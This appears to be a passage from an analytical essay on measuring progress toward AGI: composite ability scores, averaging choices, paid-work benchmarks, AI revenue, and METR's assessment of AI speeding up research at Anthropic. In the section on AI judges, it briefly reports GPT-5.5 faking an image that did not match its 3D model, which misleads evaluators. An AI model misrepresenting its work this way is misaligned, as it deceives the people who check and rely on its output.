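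In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) look at each gap separately and expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of them. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%. They point out that Anthropic's models invented facts much less often than OpenAI's, so GPT-5's zero on that item was not a limit for the whole field. They think only long-term memory needs a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

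This forecast is easier to argue with than Hanson's, because a critic can dispute a particular gap. It still depends on Khoja's guess about when a breakthrough will come, and Muehlhauser considered breakthroughs the hardest kind of event to predict.

No newer scores are available for either forecast. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from the original paper. The best result on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has since reached 90.4%, so a 2026 model would probably earn some of the missing points for induction. The memory score is harder to guess, though Epoch AI's board-game tests suggest that models still learn little from practice.

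Hendrycks and colleagues published task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone could do the grading. They see this as a strength, since examiners can use the best test available at the time. But two examiners may give the same model different scores, so a difference of a few points between two models could be due to the examiners.

### How far strength can offset weakness

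The total is an arithmetic mean, so a gain in mathematics offsets an equal loss in memory. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would get nine points toward AGI from these two abilities, although it could not retain anything between sessions. He doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

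Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the total depends on this choice. He uses the generalised mean, a formula that includes several familiar averages:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities, and *p* sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. At *p* = 0 the formula divides by zero, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

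Suppose one system scores 90% on eight abilities and 10% on the other two, while another scores 60% on all ten:

| Average | *p* | Uneven system | Even system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 74% | 60% |
| Geometric | 0 | 58% | 60% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 35% | 60% |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10% | 60% |

The uneven system is either well ahead of the even one or far behind it, depending on the value of *p*. Fourati avoids choosing a single value by averaging the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. His measure gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. (He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.)

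The 24% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces each zero with the equivalent of 0.0001%. If he had used 1% instead, which no test of memory could distinguish from 0.0001%, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 39% rather than 16%, and its combined score about 36% rather than 24%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is closer to the truth than 58% because GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But that score measures the share of puzzles solved, not how far AI has come toward AGI. If the two were the same, the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores from 18% to 90% would mean that AI went from 18% to 90% of the way to AGI in less than a year.

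His underlying point is sound for many jobs, since an assistant with no lasting memory cannot learn a company's procedures, however good it is at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts and warn that a model that scored 90% in total but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

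Human cases show that a strict average can go wrong too. A person born deaf might score close to zero on auditory processing, which would greatly lower their geometric mean, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most kinds of lasting memory after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. How much a weakness matters depends on what the person or machine has to do, so no single value of *p* suits every purpose.

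All of these averages give 100% to a system that scores 100% on every ability, so the dispute is about the intermediate values, which forecasters extrapolate. If only the lowest score counts, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, which would mean that AI made no progress between 2023 and 2025.

### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's proposal avoids the averaging problem by not producing a total. It builds on *Levels of AGI*, the company's 2023 framework, which treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. A "competent" AI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" matches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" matches the 99th. An AGI has to reach its level across a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT ranked as an "emerging" AGI, the lowest level of general AI. But the framework did not supply tests for placing a new system on the scale.

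In 2026, Burnell and colleagues described how such tests might work. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

Examiners would test the system on each faculty with several kinds of task, using private, independently checked questions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for all such tests. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults, representative of the population except that all would have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

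Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the tasks behind their ten-ability score. They say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which goes beyond having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score less than 100%, but nobody knows how much less. A model that scores 57% is therefore fewer than 43 points behind a typical graduate.

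A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be more well-rounded than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. They are related, so the share is larger, but it is still small. Equal steps in percentile also need not be equal gains in score. On a test with normally distributed scores, an improvement that lifts a system from the 50th percentile to the 84th would lift it only to the 98th if repeated.

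The framework was still a plan when it was published, and its paper illustrates the method with three invented systems. Half of the faculties in the profile lacked adequate tests, so Burnell and colleagues launched the framework with a competition that offered $200,000 for tests of those five: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Hendrycks's team and Burnell's team at DeepMind both started from human psychology and ended with ten items, but their lists differ considerably. GPT-5 gets 20 of its 57 points on Hendrycks's score from mathematics and from reading and writing, neither of which is a separate faculty in DeepMind's taxonomy. Speed is worth a tenth of Hendrycks's score, whereas Burnell's team measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Muehlhauser's complaint that nobody knows how to divide up human abilities still applies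 to lists based on psychology.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists learned what their tests measure by giving them to people. Someone who can hold a long list of digits in mind usually also solves unfamiliar problems well, so a quick memory test gives some indication of how well a person reasons. GPT-4 got full marks for holding text in working memory and none for reasoning. Very few people would have such a profile, and a psychologist who predicted the model's reasoning from its memory score would have badly overestimated it.

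Aguilera Briones therefore leaves open whether adapted test items measure the same property in a machine as in a person. Evidence that the tests work for humans is not enough to settle this. He also separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from Hendrycks and colleagues' choices about how to adapt and weight the tests and what counts as AGI. The theory's good record does not support those choices.

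Khoja and Hiscott give an example, though they use it to make a different point. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which people complete patterns of shapes, to test reasoning. Leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive the puzzles as text rather than as pictures. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models can reason well enough but have trouble seeing. If they are right, the picture version measures mainly vision in a model and mainly reasoning in a sighted adult. The text version has a problem too, since whoever describes a puzzle in words may already have done part of the reasoning by picking out the features that matter.

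Published intelligence tests may also be in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to rephrase questions or write similar new ones, and they say that passing their sample questions does not prove that a system can do the task. Changing the questions would help to catch memorised answers, but it would not show whether a model that answers a new question correctly is using the ability the question was meant to test.

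Burnell and colleagues address part of this problem by judging what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. They also want to test each faculty in several formats, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd format. They describe their taxonomy as a starting point that will need revision. For instance, current models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and human psychology has no category for that.

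The two teams disagree most sharply about aids such as search engines. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking facts up, or keeping a very long record of a conversation, as ways to compensate for a model's poor memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they make AI look more general than it is. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, with its built-in tools. They admit that a history quiz would then test internet searching, and suggest that the people the product is compared with should at least have the same tools.

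A product that saves notes and consults them a week later could get credit for memory under one approach and little or none under the other. An employer may be satisfied if the notes work, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds fail when a task builds up weeks of context. An examiner could check this by running a test for that long.

### Abilities with few tests

Estimates may also leave out other abilities because companies seldom test for them. Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape what people do but leave little trace in text and other recorded behaviour. Their examples include noticing one's own mistakes, dropping a strategy that isn't working, and understanding other people's feelings.

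To see how often companies measure such things, they collected the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when releasing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They sorted the benchmarks using an existing scheme that divides mental functions into those AI has largely mastered, those with partial progress and those researchers have rarely explored. Nearly all the benchmarks tested only functions in the first two groups, the second of which includes planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires working with unfamiliar rules, and a customer-service test in which the model has to cooperate with a user.

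GPT-5.2 did the sorting. Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times to check that the results were stable, but a model can make the same mistake consistently. The survey also covers only what three companies chose to publish with models from late 2025. Since then, ARC-AGI-3 has added a test of learning unfamiliar games.

A small experiment shows what such benchmarks can miss. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models to write a program for practising checkmate-in-one chess positions. The models produced working boards with draggable pieces, which many novice programmers would find hard. But they often filled the boards with impossible positions, and none did the task reliably, even though the programs already included chess software that could have checked the positions. When the researchers gave one system repeated feedback, it kept using the same failing approach. They expect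 later models to fix this fault, but are concerned that the next one will be hard to predict.

The weights also matter for social cognition, executive functions and metacognition, which are three of the ten faculties in DeepMind's taxonomy. Under the Hendrycks scoring, understanding what others believe is worth two points, adapting to a changed rule is worth one, and monitoring one's own thinking is not scored separately. A model that was very poor at all of these might lose only a few points on the Hendrycks scale but would have a severe weakness in three-tenths of DeepMind's profile.

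Mineault and colleagues attribute the uneven abilities to a shortage of training data that records how people think. They suggest collecting more of it, including about 500 hours of brain recordings as a first step. Nobody has tried this on the scale they propose, and models have improved quickly at some neglected tasks without it, as the ARC-AGI scores show.

Psychologists have long records of how people's test scores relate to later success at school and work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how their ten faculties relate to what an AI system can do in practice. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects, for example, but to confirm this, researchers would have to compare the profiles of many systems with their results on real projects. In the meantime, Burnell and colleagues advise anyone deploying an AI system to test it on the actual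 work.

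## Revenue, jobs and paid work

Companies that pay for AI test it on actual work and can stop paying if the results are poor. This makes revenue an attractive measure of progress, since customers judge a model by how well it does the tasks they need done, such as checking a contract, rather than by its exam scores. Revenue also fits OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

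But the charter's definition is hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of which people AI has to outperform, and whether anyone can tell that it does before companies put the systems to use. Laws can also delay that use. If only doctors may sign prescriptions, for example, AI will generate little revenue from prescribing, no matter how well it can do it.

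### The OpenAI-Microsoft clause

For several years, Microsoft's rights to sell OpenAI's technology depended on this definition, because they were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over time. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

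A profit figure is easier to check than a claim that AI can do most work, but it is weak evidence of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A company that puts all its income into building better AI may report losses for years, however capable its systems become. OpenAI was losing money when the threshold became public and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

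In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, in which case fixed dates would have replaced a milestone that nobody could define.

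### Two tests built from paid work

Researchers can measure economic ability more directly by giving AI the kind of work that people are paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

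The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. They were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000 for all the projects, so Manus had mostly managed the cheaper ones. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the AI work they reviewed to be poor and more than a third to be incomplete, including videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but this isn't strong evidence that they judged well, because agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the work that evaluators had passed, which guards against undeserved passes but not against undeserved failures.

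OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, as the occupations that pay the most in total wages and involve mainly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment.

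For the published results, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a small difference between two models may mean little.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Written by professionals |
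| Typical output | Designs, videos, 3D models | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. By July the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%.)

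Part of that rise came from giving the agents more time and resources. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $150 and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and added software, so the models themselves probably improved a good deal too.

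### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026, a reader could have concluded from GDPval that AI matched professionals on three-quarters of their work, or from the Remote Labor Index that it matched them on almost none. The results differ mainly because the tests cover different work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, because its designers needed projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. That requirement excluded one of AI's strengths, back-end programming, which builds the parts of software that users never see.

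GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also set different standards. GDPval counts a win for the AI when an expert prefers its work to a fellow professional's, even if the expert thinks the AI's work still needs corrections. The Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept as finished.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken people and found that AI did no worse on the long ones. This counts against Brand and Burnham's earlier view that the length of the projects also helps explain the index's low scores. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI therefore fails for this mixture of work.

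Human judges make such tests slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. The AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are poor at operating the software needed to do that.

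Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for it, would probably have general abilities and could learn new jobs as they appeared. Such an AI would come close to meeting Muehlhauser's condition (b). But a perfect score on either test would demonstrate far less than the ability to do all remote work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, and its instructions supply the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context.

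Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change jobs before replacing them, with people spending more of their time assigning work to AI and checking the results. They also found that about 5% of GDPval tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One task is to give an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now do by looking up what happened.

### Revenue and adoption

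Revenue covers whatever customers buy, including work that no test designer thought of. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024 to $105 billion a year by August 2026. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic and OpenAI count their revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic reports the full price and OpenAI reports only its own share. The difference is large because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such providers. Nolan (2026) reports this figure in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, based on Anthropic's October filing to go public.

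The share of US firms that use AI grew only from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, while combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. Most of the revenue increase must therefore have come from customers spending more. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) supports this, giving Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The share of firms using AI does not measure that increase in spending.

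Higher spending doesn't always lead to more finished work. Two studies from 2026 found that AI increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished or reviewed work. In one, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, coding activity rose by up to 180% while software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Writing code is only one part of making a product. If it is 30% of the work on a release, a team that could produce code instantly would release only about 43% more, because the other 70% would take as long as before.

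### How revenue can mislead

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and better AI tends to lower the price. Suppose a company buys 1,000 translations from an AI provider at $10 each. If the price falls to $1 and the company orders 5,000, the provider's revenue drops from $10,000 to $5,000 while the work done rises fivefold. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would think AI had become less useful.

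Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and its price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI produced a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year in the United States alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were then earning about $30 billion a year worldwide.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure that falling prices can't distort in this way. "Autoflation" is the percentage they would save on the total cost of their projects if each one went to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who could do it acceptably. For example, if two projects cost $500 each and AI can do one of them for $50, the total falls from $1,000 to $550, a saving of 45%. If the AI's price then drops to $5, the saving rises to 49.5%, even though the AI company earns a tenth as much.

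Low revenue can also mean that customers have been slow to use what AI can already do. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change how they worked and governments had to change the rules. You and Bye expect AI revenue to keep growing for a while even if the models stop improving, because more people will start using the existing ones.

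High revenue can also mislead, because a fairly narrow product can earn a lot. You and Bye suggest that the surge of 2026 may have come from coding agents, which became worth paying for in late 2025. If so, revenue grew because AI passed an important threshold in one kind of work, and growth could slow again until AI passes one in another. A few buyers can also have a large effect on revenue. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

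### Testing the link between revenue and capability

Some forecasters nevertheless use revenue to predict what AI will be able to do. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added it to a model that forecasts when AI companies would sooner give up their human programmers than their AI ones. The project assumes that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue growth = 10^(*points gained* / 15)

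The project applies this to the leading company, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic makes a cleaner test, because it doesn't change when customers switch from one to the other. The following comparison uses You and Bye's revenue estimates and the index's record scores at about the same dates:

| Period | Points gained | Growth predicted | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 13 to 17 | 7- to 13-fold | 3.1-fold |
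| 2025 | about 10 | 4.9-fold | 4.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | about 9 | 4.2-fold | 3.5-fold |

The rule works well for 2025, fairly well for 2026 and badly for 2024. The poor fit in 2024 may be partly due to delay, because much of that year's gain came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the full version of o1 appeared only two weeks before the end of the year. But a short delay can't explain the whole gap, because over 2024 and 2025 together the rule predicts at least 35-fold growth, while revenue grew about 14-fold.

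Over shorter periods the link is weaker still. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, the rule implies that revenue rises by about 71% every quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132%, 144% and then 47% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Some of the early growth came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and that has little to do with progress in AI as a whole.

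Revenue has also not tracked practical usefulness closely. When the AI Futures Project compared its *AI 2027* scenario with events, revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level but AI's contribution to speeding up research only 17%, as an essay on Second Thoughts points out. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

The project's forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power companies set aside for customers. They expect revenue growth to slow, and they give revenue less weight than their preferred measure, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. They also have to guess how much revenue would correspond to the automation of programming. They found it encouraging that their three methods produced similar dates, but they admit they may have unconsciously chosen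 values that fit their existing views.

You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Revenue on that scale would be hard to explain without AGI, so an extreme enough figure might meet condition (b). But by then nobody would need a proxy to tell that AGI had arrived. Also, if competition kept prices low, AI could do most of the world's work without its makers ever earning that much.

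## How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Forecasters watch this use of AI more closely than its use in accounting or law because it could change how fast AI improves at everything else. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. AI might then quickly gain abilities it lacks today, so forecasters can use the speedup in AI research as a measure whichever definition of AGI they prefer.

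*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes the feedback loop that worries people, recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner, and that model then does more of the work on its successor. But progress accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. If each model makes research 50% faster and the next improvement takes 50% more work, new models will keep arriving at the same pace.

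### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

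METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

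The interval does not include the uncertainty from every choice METR made. Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

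### What the unreleased models added

Estimates of the acceleration rose within a few weeks:

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models (November) | 1.9 times |

The last increase came from adding models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. The blog TheZvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but they all fall at the end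 of a series that covers only a year, so they strongly affect its slope.

Public and private estimates also differed in August, when Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

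The difference matters because Anthropic had promised to take stronger security measures before AI let it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 compute forecast and now works at METR, thought the company had probably crossed it. But the measurement's interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the company's speedup is above or below two.

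### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it in late 2025, but that METR did not think these could explain how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace. Employees told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, although the investigators saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

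An argument from elimination is weak if it leaves out a plausible alternative. Naam, the critic of METR's time-horizon chart, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They do not establish how much AI contributed. METR saw internal data that outside economists lack, but Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning from the public version, so readers cannot follow it.

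In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave this estimate little weight, reasoning that people had put little effort into their answers and that one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

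METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, but METR no longer trusts that kind of trial to measure the size of the speedup, because some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

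Counting code is more objective than asking people, but the results are harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, then under one common economic assumption total output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means twice the output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would not double Anthropic's progress if their experiments had to wait for computing power.

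### Weak points in METR's estimate

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should. The redactions weaken the 80% attribution more than the 1.9 estimate, because METR published the interval for that estimate and the results of its alternative analyses.

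The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can score, so the pace of progress could double on the index without doubling elsewhere. METR's November tests found public models much weaker at judgement than at programming.

The estimate also depends on the earlier period. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than METR measured, the ratio drops from 1.9 to about 1.5. Naam similarly says that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

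Other errors would make the estimate too low. METR notes that some growth rates had recently risen again and that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

### OpenAI's success rates

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without help. Its November update reports large gains since March:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
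| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. The three broad categories below cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other rows are narrower tasks reported by OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
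| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose they delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models. If half the tasks are of each kind, agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grows to four-fifths of the tasks, the success rate rises to 68% even though the agents are no better. The success rate can also understate progress, because people tend to delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

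OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 40% fewer people matches the full team without them, the agents raise its output by at most two-thirds, assuming that output grows no faster than headcount. These answers are still opinions, and they come from a different company, but the gain they imply is far below Anthropic's 12-fold figure. The researchers may have answered more carefully because they had to weigh the agents against something else they need.

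OpenAI's version of the capability index shows a smaller speed-up than Anthropic's. It rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, against Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only 17% faster, even though OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap, and OpenAI paused some training during the summer to improve security. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent.

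### Naam's argument from real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses published success rates to compare benchmark results with real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Converting the capability index into a time horizon at the same success rate gives 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

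The choice of 80% has a large effect on this result. The following rough estimates come from fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month:

| Task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 50% success | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% values are less reliable because there are only two success rates for each month and the 80% values describe tasks much shorter than any in the data.

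METR's earlier work also offers an explanation for the gap at 50% success. Naam quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means at 50% success, which seems likely, his estimate is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's figure. METR found that a project's maintainers work 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. This could explain most of the gap, because OpenAI's tasks come from its own staff and benchmark times are closer to the contractors'.

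This reply does not justify forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to AI. Employers have experienced staff and usually want better than even odds of success, so Naam's figures are more useful for such forecasts.

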